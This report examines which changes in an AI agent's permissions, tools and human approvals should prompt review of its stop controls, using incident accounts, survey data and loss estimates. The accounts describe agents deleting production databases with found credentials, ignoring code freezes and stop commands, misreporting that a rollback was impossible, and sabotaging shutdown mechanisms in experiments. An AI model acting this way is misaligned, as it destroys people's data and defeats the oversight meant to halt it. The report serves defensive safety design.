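# Which changes in an AI agent's permissions and tool access should trigger review of its stop controls

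## Permissions, tools and stop controls

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps towards a goal, such as searching, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. A stop control is any means for an authorised person or system to halt the agent's activity, together with the procedure for using it. Engineers design and test a stop control for a particular combination of model, tools, access rights, approvals and connections, called the reviewed configuration. Some later changes to the agent don't affect the stop control, but others defeat it without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it during ordinary work. Organisations therefore need to know which changes should trigger a review.

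Agents change a lot after deployment, and for good reasons. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that deploy agents to begin with few users, few tools and low-risk systems, then expand. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two agents with no connection to external tool servers. It added a third in April 2026, and the second phase opens connections to approved servers one at a time and extends the agents to other agencies, then to outside contractors. Each step is sensible, but it moves the agents further from the configuration in which someone last tested the stop controls. Smaller changes can happen without a plan. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, when a user approves a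 shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the approval is permanent for that project or command.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, states that changes to a deployed agent's model, tools or environment require a fresh assessment of whether its controls are still adequate. Taken literally, this means a review after every such change, which no organisation will keep up for long. The need for a review could also go unnoticed, because the people who add a tool may well not be the people who would have to stop the agent using it. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) under design and development, and interruptibility under operation and monitoring. IMDA's model allocation of duties is similar, with product teams designing the agent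 and cybersecurity teams responding to incidents.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To make it act, developers place it inside a harness, the software that carries out the model's requests and controls which actions it can take. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a search, a database write or a payment. The model responds with a request, such as to call the email tool with a particular address and text. The harness checks the request against its rules, may require a person's approval, and then passes the request to the email system with a credential. The credential is a key, token or account that the email system uses to identify the agent and grant it access. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces its next request.

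A permission is a right, enforced by software, to perform a given action on a given resource. An instruction telling the agent not to delete records does not limit its permissions, because the deletion will still go through if the model requests it. IMDA therefore prefers blocking the call with access controls to prompting the agent not to make it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, argues that a model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program executes it. An operator can revoke that program's credential, close its account or sever its connection, and these measures work whatever the model writes. A usable stop therefore does not have to wait until someone solves the problem of making models obedient. But a deployed agent usually relies on several programs (one that drives the model, connectors to the tools, and the services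 behind those connectors), often on servers that belong to different firms. A new tool can therefore add a place where activity continues after the operator has halted the rest.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties that the word "powerful" tends to blur. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. A software engineering agent can sit at either end of both:

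| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read a particular file, cannot write files or reach the web | Browses the web and modifies files, but with human approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, with no write access and no access to external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes on its own |

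IMDA describes two levels of human involvement between full approval and none. At the first, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment or database write. At the second, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. When no approval is required, the person only observes and may audit the work afterwards.

Removing approvals and enlarging the action-space affect a stop differently. When every step needs approval, refusing is a fairly good way to stop the agent, because it waits and nothing further happens. Without the approvals, the agent has the same tools, but someone has to notice a problem and actively intervene. If the approvals stay but the action-space grows, a person can still refuse any step, but a single mistaken approval can now change a live system, where before it could only open a file.

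Counting tools is a poor way to measure either property. A computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. Adding that one tool may be a larger change than adding twenty narrow database queries, and a review rule based on the number of tools would miss it.

### What each kind of stop halts

Stо​p controls act at different points in a system, so they leave different things running. Perez identifies six points where an operator or authority can halt an agentic system, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. Lu examines the work an agent has already set in motion, such as delegated tasks, scheduled actions and programs that run independently. The rough outline below combines the two and covers only the measures an organisation using an agent can normally take itself.

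| Stop control | What it halts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | Whatever the model stops requesting, if it complies | Everything, if it does not comply |
| Ending the agent's process | The harness, and with it the execution of new requests | Programs the agent launched, tasks it scheduled or delegated, a second copy of the harness elsewhere |
| Revoking credentials | New access to systems that check those credentials | The process itself, requests already accepted, access through other credentials |
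| Cutting network access | Traffic between the agent's machine and other systems | Work on the local machine, jobs already running on other machines |
| Disabling one tool | One type of action | Every other tool, through which the agent may find another route |
| Moving to a safe state | Activity in a planned order, with open work closed or handed over | Anything the plan omitted |

The first row is the weakest. In shutdown experiments described in a later section, some models sabotaged the mechanism meant to switch them off. The opposite failure also occurs, since anyone who can join the conversation can use a stop that works by conversation. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

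Unlike the measures in the other rows, the safe state in the last row is a condition, one in which the agent and the systems tied to it can be left halted without further harm. Reaching it may take several of the other measures in a particular order. Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, where abruptly cutting the power can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. For an agent halfway through moving records between two databases, the equivalent would be to finish or reverse the current batch before revoking access. The EU's AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" for high-risk systems but, as Perez points out, does not define the term.

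Products often combine these measures. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs an agent in a sandbox, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when someone restarts the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox cuts off its supervising program, so a frozen agent cannot resume. Freezing the agent does not by itself prevent it from resuming.

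A product's name does not reveal any of this. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage internal requests, offers agents that start automatically when a record meets some condition. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that looks for start rules firing repeatedly on the same records. (ServiceNow calls these rules "triggers", but this report uses that word for changes that require a review.) By default, the feature counts a day as abnormal when at least 25 records have each set off the agent five times, for a minimum of 125 runs. It checks once a day, and its default settings send warning emails but do not disable anything. If the customer turns on enforcement, the feature deactivates the start rule on the third consecutive abnormal day.

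This is reasonable protection against a runaway bill, and ServiceNow is open about that purpose, since each unnecessary run costs the customer money. But an agent that made one disastrous change to one record would not come near the threshold. The overview on the same page says the feature "automatically disables the agent", while the detailed settings show that it disables the rule that starts the agent, and only in a mode that is off by default. A manager who recorded the feature as a kill switch because of the overview would be relying on a cost alarm.

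Other definitions of "kill switch" have little in common with this one. The "legal kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI* revokes authority, which invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts and directs). The trade publication TechTarget applies the name to anything from a dashboard button to a spending limit, and notes that no overarching design standard exists. "Hard stop" also has more than one meaning. Perez uses it to mean revoking the system's identity and authorisations, whereas TechTarget includes cutting network connections and ending the agent's running software. Reviewers therefore have to ask exactly what a given stop control affects.

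### Five conditions for a working stop

Anyone who signs off an agent's stop control is vouching, at least implicitly, that when an authorised person sends a signal, all the agent's activity will end within a stated time and leave a safe state. Nearly every part of that claim depends on the agent's configuration. For example, "all activity" covers more for an agent that can schedule jobs on other machines than for one that only reads files. The claim holds only if five conditions are all met. Each of the next five sections covers one condition and the changes that break it.

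1. The stop acts soon enough. Stop time runs from the first harmful action until the agent's activity has ceased, so it includes detection and decision as well as the halt itself. One of the scenarios in Perez is an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

2. Someone notices and decides. A perfectly engineered stop does nothing if nobody uses it. Perez cites aviation, where pilots on an unstable approach are supposed to break off the landing and do so in only about 3% of cases.

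3. The stop reaches everything the agent has set going. Lu would have the operator keep a record of the work each agent starts or delegates and of the permissions that work uses, then cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access from that record. A separate verifier checks whether anything is still running.

4. The agent cannot alter the stop. In Lu's design this protection covers the records as well as the shutdown controls. An agent with no access to the switch but with write access to the list of running tasks could leave the switch intact and make it miss.

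5. Stopping is itself safe. Lu gives the example of a program set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so that halting the agent sets off new activity. Where a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

A single change can break more than one of these conditions on the stop. Suppose the software engineering agent in the top-left cell of the earlier table moves to the bottom-right. It can now deploy code faster than anyone reads it (the first condition), with no approval step where a person would look (the second), and perhaps to a service that other teams need to keep running (the fifth). The conditions can also conflict. In Lu's example, the fifth condition requires disabling the waiting task before halting the agent, which may take more time than the first condition allows. An organisation that fixes one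 weakness therefore has some reason to check the others again.

Reducing an agent's permissions can also undermine its stop controls. If an orderly stop relies on the agent to close its open transactions, removing its write access, normally a security improvement, leaves those transactions open when the agent is stopped. Most problems come from wider permissions, and most of the evidence concerns them, but a rule that exempts every reduction in access from review would leave this case unreviewed.

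## Write access, speed and irreversible actions

A stop control limits damage only if it takes effect before the damage is done. Wider permissions can defeat it without altering it, because they let the agent do more harm in the time the stop takes. A rough estimate shows how:

> Expected loss before the halt = actions per minute × loss per action × stop time + loss from actions already sent and beyond recall

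"Actions per minute" counts only harmful actions that take effect while the agent is still running. If one payment in ten is wrong, the figure is a tenth of the payment rate, although such a fault will probably also take longer to notice. "Loss per action" is the average amount the organisation does not recover, so if the bank reverses a payment in full, the only loss is some staff time. Stop time is the number of minutes it takes to detect the problem, decide to stop the agent and halt it. The last term covers requests that another system has accepted and will carry out after the agent has halted, such as payment orders waiting for a bank's overnight run.

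Suppose an agent pays suppliers, making 2 payments a minute at $50 each, and the organisation needs 15 minutes to stop it (the figures are illustrative). If it malfunctions so that every payment is a loss, and no payments are pending at the bank, $1,500 is at risk. If the organisation later allows 20 payments a minute at $200 each, the amount at risk would rise to $60,000, forty times as much, even though the stop control has not changed and would still take 15 minutes in a test.

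To bring the loss back to $1,500, the organisation would have to stop the agent in 22.5 seconds. A better switch would not achieve that. If the organisation takes ten of the 15 minutes to notice the problem, four to decide and one to halt the agent, an instant halt would save only $4,000 of the $60,000.

The estimate works for steady losses of similar size but not for rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes the same 20 actions a minute, and one in 10,000 destroys a database worth $2 million. The average loss per action is again $200, so the formula again gives $60,000 for 15 minutes. But most 15-minute periods would pass without any loss, and about 3 in 100 would cost $2 million because the stop would come after the database was destroyed.

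It also understates losses that compound. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. If the loss doubles in each five-minute period, the last five minutes of a 15-minute stop add more loss than the first ten.

Some losses have no sensible price, such as a leaked medical record or a patient who misses treatment because an agent booked the wrong date. For these, counting the people or records affected is better than inventing a dollar figure.

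### Changes that raise the loss

The most familiar change is from read access to write access. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, although it can still leak what it reads. With write access, the agent's mistakes can also damage the database. This change is probably becoming more common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

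Moving an agent from test data to production data (the live records a business runs on) leaves its actions the same but makes each mistake more harmful. A successful test on harmless data therefore shows little about how much damage a failure would do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the OpenClaw assistant on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. When she connected it to her real mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails despite her commands to stop, according to *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* on the news site 24tv.ua.

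Access to external systems mainly affects what the organisation can undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Nobody can unsend those emails, and some may create a contract or a sale. External access also makes a malfunction more likely, since an inbox or website can contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent.

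Higher rate limits and spending limits increase the first two terms, and because the terms multiply, doubling both limits quadruples the loss. These changes are easy to overlook because they usually involve only editing a number on a settings page. Speed also makes detection harder, and IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

General computer use makes the estimate hard to calculate. A reviewer can read the maximum loss per action from the definition of a tool that issues refunds of up to $50, but with a browser the maximum depends on what the logged-in account permits. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a structured tool call names an operation and its inputs, so the receiving service can check and record it. This is harder when the agent performs the same operation through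 clicks. They suggest that a narrow coding agent whose changes people can inspect may be easier to verify than a stronger model working through a screen.

The rights to delete, pay, publish and deploy deserve separate treatment, because they often include actions that nobody can reverse.

### How long an action stays reversible

For a stop, it matters who can reverse an action, how completely and until when. Organisations often label actions simply as reversible or irreversible, which leaves out these details. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production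 deployments and changes to permissions.

This division seems sensible, but a reviewer audits a sample of the automated requests only every two weeks. Dayos justifies this by saying that every action in that group can be reversed. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but if the wrong person has used it for ten days to copy files, withdrawing it does not retrieve the copies. A reversible action can therefore cause irreversible harm, which grows the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

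### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

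heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the agent had write access to live data because Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin had not realised this. With a shared database, an agent moves from test data to production data as soon as the developer loads real records, even if no one edits a permission. A rule requiring review only when permissions change would not have triggered one here.

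Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change, but the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin later tried again to freeze the code, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

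It is less certain how long the deletion took. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying it destroyed months of work "in seconds", but the model generated that text afterwards, and it is not a measurement. The agent also said that a rollback (returning the system to an earlier saved state) was impossible, but Lemkin then performed one successfully. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed, so an organisation should get recovery instructions from another source.

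Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the production database and, for most apps, can view production data only through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the user publishes the app, but the user has to approve them first. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days.

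### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a Railway access token that it had found in an unrelated file.

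PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. One request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. He responded quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that was far too late to stop the deletion.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of reservations for people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping these customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

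Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company recovered the database with all the customer's data. He mentions off-site backups that Railway keeps for disasters, but does not say outright that the recovery came from them. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower token types existed but the setup process did not make the choice clear.

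In Abdelwahab's account, the most important detail for a stop control is how long a deletion could be undone. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. An organisation that replaced the dashboard with a direct connection, perhaps for speed, would therefore have lost the 48 hours without granting any new right. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

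### What has to replace the stop

If the first harmful action does all the damage, the loss is the same whether the stop takes a second or an hour, so improving the stop is a waste of effort.

A fast series of smaller losses is different, as a case from September 2026 shows. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, which relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to live files. A cleanup followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* gives the time as 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. No person would have reacted in time, but an automatic limit on deletions could have halted the cleanup after ten seconds, which would have saved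 about nine-tenths of the files if the rate was steady. Such a limit would not have helped in the PocketOS case, which involved only one request.

For a single irreversible action, the organisation needs protection that works before the action or survives it.

**Prior approval.** IMDA recommends a human checkpoint before actions such as permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments. Software has to enforce the checkpoint, because telling the agent to ask first failed in both deletion cases. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the action through a separate channel, such as a text message. An agent can type a name, so the separate channel is much stronger, provided the agent cannot read the phone's messages. Approval also depends on a person paying attention, which the next section examines.

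Delaying an irreversible action gives the organisation time to stop it. For example, if a deletion takes effect after 48 hours, the organisation can cancel it before then, as long as someone checks the list of pending deletions in time and the agent cannot skip the wait. Delays suit deletions and large payments better than work that has to happen immediately.

A backup is outside an agent's reach only if no credential the agent could find can delete it. PocketOS's most recent backups did not meet this condition. A backup also has to be recent, and someone has to be able to restore it quickly, because even a complete recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption for PocketOS's customers. Backups do not help with payments or published messages.

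### Triggers and a numerical threshold

Some changes should trigger a review regardless of the estimate, because they make the estimate unreliable or add actions that a stop may not be able to contain. Most of these changes happen only a few times in an agent's lifetime, so reviewing them all should be manageable. Whether other changes trigger a review can depend on the estimate.

| Change | When to review the stop control |
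|---|---|
| First write access to a live system | Always |
| Real records or real users in a system the agent can already write to | Always, even if nobody has edited a permission |
| First ability to act on systems or people outside the organisation | Always |
| New right to delete, pay, publish or deploy | Always |
| General computer use in place of named tools | Always |
| Shorter undo period, new route to the same action, or backups moved to where the agent can reach them | Always |
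| Higher limits on rate, amount or total spending | When the estimated loss passes the threshold |

Zhu and Cai similarly propose widening an agent's range of actions only where there is evidence that, among other things, failures can be detected and recovered from safely. They present this as a rule of thumb, not an empirical finding.

To set the threshold, the deployer decides the largest loss it would accept from one malfunction. IMDA leaves such amounts to each organisation, and someone accountable for the money should decide. The deployer then subtracts the value of anything that could be waiting in other systems and divides the remainder by the stop time. With a maximum loss of $10,000, an empty queue and a stop time of 15 minutes, the threshold is about $667 at risk per minute. The payment agent in the earlier example began at $100 a minute, well below this threshold. Its new rate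 of $4,000 a minute is far above the threshold, so the change needs a review.

The stop time should be the longest the organisation has measured, not the average. If stopping the agent takes 30 minutes at night, the threshold for an agent that runs at night falls to about $333 a minute. The deployer should compare that threshold with the most the software permits the agent to spend per minute, not with what it normally spends. An agent that usually makes three $40 payments a minute spends $120 a minute, but if it has permission for 20 payments a minute of up to $200 each, it could spend $4,000 a minute when it malfunctions.

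A fixed amount also catches gradual growth. If only increases above 25% triggered a review, five successive increases of 20% would pass without one and leave the agent with about two and a half times its original limit.

When a change exceeds the threshold, the deployer can shorten the stop time, reduce the limits or impose a total cap in the payment system. With a cap of $10,000 a day, the payment system refuses further payments once the agent has spent that much, even if nobody has noticed a problem. A malfunction that runs past midnight could still spend twice that amount. The cap also blocks legitimate payments, and an agent spending $4,000 a minute would reach it in two and a half minutes. Checking each payment separately would not limit the total, since 300 payments of $200 could each pass. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds", limits on what individually permitted actions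 can add up to, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in controlling what agents may do. Raising a total cap should itself count as a change to the agent's limits.

For harms that can't be measured in money, the deployer can run the same calculation with people or records instead of dollars. An agent that sends 20 messages a minute, with a stop time of 15 minutes, could send the wrong medical advice to 300 patients before anyone halts it. If the organisation would accept no more than ten, it needs to be able to stop the agent within 30 seconds or approve the messages before they go out.

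## Unattended operation and removed human approvals

Requiring approval before an action is itself a stop, because the agent waits until someone responds, even if the approver is asleep or in a meeting.

Once the organisation removes the approval step, it can only halt the agent after it has acted. A reviewer could have prevented the first harmful action by refusing it, but a halt can only limit the ones that follow. The halt may work exactly as it did before, so testing the stop button would not reveal that this protection is gone.

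An agent that is refused one action may keep trying to reach the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. An approver who wants to end the whole task also has to halt the agent.

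### How approvals disappear

Users who are tired of clicking often approve a type of action permanently, as CodeBuddy users do with shell commands. The user has judged one command, but the approval also covers later ones that nobody has read. How much this matters depends on the type of action. Permission to run a code formatter is narrow, while permission to run any Python script covers almost everything the computer can do.

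An organisation can also hand approvals to a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. When a user switches to this mode, the software suspends blanket approvals that are known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would run without being checked by the classifier.

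On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the test is weak evidence about overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

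This classifier does some of the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask. But the classifier raises no alarm when it wrongly allows an action, so someone has to discover the mistake another way. Anthropic calls the mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, and arguably a step back for people who check every action carefully. A reviewer should ask which of these groups the organisation belonged to before the change.

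Users have a natural moment to check an agent's work when it finishes or asks a question, so longer runs give them fewer chances to look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works between these moments. The median was only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. An average would have hidden this growth, so a review rule should refer to the longest run the software permits.

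Scheduled and overnight operation can lengthen stop time even when the agent's tools stay the same, because the person on call has to wake up and log in. Scheduled tasks may also run late. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the February 2026 rules for scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent. If the computer was asleep at the scheduled time, the task ran once the computer woke up. Someone who had planned to watch the agent at 9 p.m. might find that it ran the next morning.

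Adding agents to one supervisor's workload has a similar effect, and a rule applied to each agent separately will not detect it. For example, when an employee leaves and a colleague takes over her agents, none of the agents' settings change.

### Whether fewer approvals give better scrutiny

A person who receives 300 approval requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, compared with 16 minutes if there are 30. If each agent sends 60 requests a day, going from one agent to five cuts the time per request from eight minutes to 96 seconds. These figures are generous, since they assume that requests arrive evenly and that the approver has no other work. An approver who can spend only one hour a day on 300 requests has 12 seconds for each.

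Twelve seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar command, but not to work out what an unfamiliar database script will do. Requiring approval for everything can therefore produce less scrutiny than requiring it for a few important actions. People who face many requests stop examining them, which is usually called approval fatigue. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

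Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably understate their own carelessness, so the last figure may well be too low. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, so the percentages do not describe developers in general. They suggest that people already pay more attention to riskier requests, which is what supporters of fewer approvals want the software to do.

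The high acceptance rate for Claude Code's permission requests is weaker evidence of user fatigue than it looks. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of requests, a widely cited figure that Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of fatigue. But if 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93%. Measuring attention requires knowing how many of the accepted requests should have been refused.

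In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The advance rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, which counts against replacing case-by-case decisions with standing policies. But people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked, so there is also reason not to rely on case-by-case approval. Both results arose at least partly because participants who could set rules mostly chose "ask me", which sent the decisions back to them.

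Whether removing approvals helps depends largely on how well the organisation can tell trivial requests from dangerous ones. Suppose 4 of the day's 300 requests are dangerous, and a hurried approver catches half of them. The organisation then drops approval for 270 requests it considers trivial. The approver now has 16 minutes for each of the remaining 30 and catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them. If three of the four dangerous requests are among those 30, the approver catches 2.7 on average instead of 2. If only two are, the average falls to 1.8. With these invented detection rates, removing approvals helps only if more than about 56% of the dangerous requests (50 divided by 90) still reach the approver.

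Sorting requests this well is difficult. The cleanup in the previous section began as routine work on a test copy, and many organisations would have classed it as trivial, but it deleted 48,218 live files. Removing approval for reading files in a closed workspace is fairly safe, but removing it for all "file operations" is not, because those include deletion.

Reducing the number of requests also does little to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes because it is usually right. Unlike fatigue, which comes from volume, this bias can affect a single request, so an approver with 16 minutes per request can still spend two seconds on it. The bias probably gets worse as the agent improves. In the survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier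 research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may replace approval with a better form of oversight. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of runs among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The company concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. It advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action.

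This reading is plausible, and the study is large enough that the trends are hard to dismiss. The study is weaker evidence that the new arrangement stops harm. Both figures are averages across users with similar experience, so they do not show that the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. The approval figures cover accounts opened after mid-September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway. The Decoder, a news site covering AI, read the same results as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

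The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Others interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but mostly users were steering the work. Frequent redirection therefore doesn't necessarily show that a supervisor would spot a harmful action in time.

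Software development is also unusually easy to supervise, since developers can run code and see whether it works. Among customers of Anthropic's API, who use agents for many purposes, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed apparent human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its automated classification sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

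Agents can supply some of the missing checks by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but the model has to recognise its own uncertainty to ask them. It won't ask when it is confidently wrong, so an organisation shouldn't count its questions as a stop control.

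Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of checking moves into the harness, which has to set limits, keep records, interrupt the agent and support repairs. They examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 technical, security and governance sources) to see which of these functions a reader could find. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 documents, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and a means of recovery in 2.

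They chose documents rich in technical detail and measured only what those documents disclose, so some systems may have checkpoints that the documents don't mention. The imbalance still matters to a buyer, who may have little other information. A supervisor who receives a detailed log of a payment instead of a request to approve it has lost the chance to stop the payment.

### Autonomy earned through a good record

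The Singapore Consensus companion report on agents proposes graduated autonomy, in which an operator can relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Developers would base these decisions on performance data, which is better than letting approvals lapse because people are tired of them.

A record built up under approval reflects both the agent and its approver. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, the approver refuses 20, and nothing goes wrong. The outcomes are perfect, but without the approver those 20 actions would have gone ahead. The organisation should therefore count refused and corrected requests as failures of the agent. Even then, it will miss harmful requests that the approver accepted without noticing the harm, and a record with no refusals could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the approver stopped reading the requests.

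Removing approval also changes what the agent does. It works longer between checks, accumulates more material and builds on earlier mistakes that a human might have stopped by refusing approval. So the agent's record with approvals in place comes from easier conditions than the unattended operation it is supposed to justify. Old logs are even weaker evidence about rare failures (see the section on testing).

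The organisation can get better evidence with moderate effort by running the agent without approvals on a copy of the system, with realistic volumes of data, and counting the actions a careful person would have refused. It can also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved requests. If the results are good, it can drop approval for one type of action at a time, since a good record with password resets is little evidence of how the agent will handle payments.

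### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, had reason to trust her OpenClaw agent before it deleted her emails, because it had handled a small test mailbox correctly for weeks. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* both reported the deletion, although all the coverage relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

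Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she said her real mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction. When a long session reaches the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, compaction replaces older material with a summary. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began removing emails without asking.

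The approval was therefore the first stop to fail. It existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and no software blocked the deletions. The larger volume of email in the second mailbox was enough to make it fail, even though nobody had changed a permission or an approval setting.

Yue then tried to stop the agent from her phone. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports her three messages as "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". None of them worked, and she stopped the agent by running to the Mac mini that hosted it and killing all its processes.

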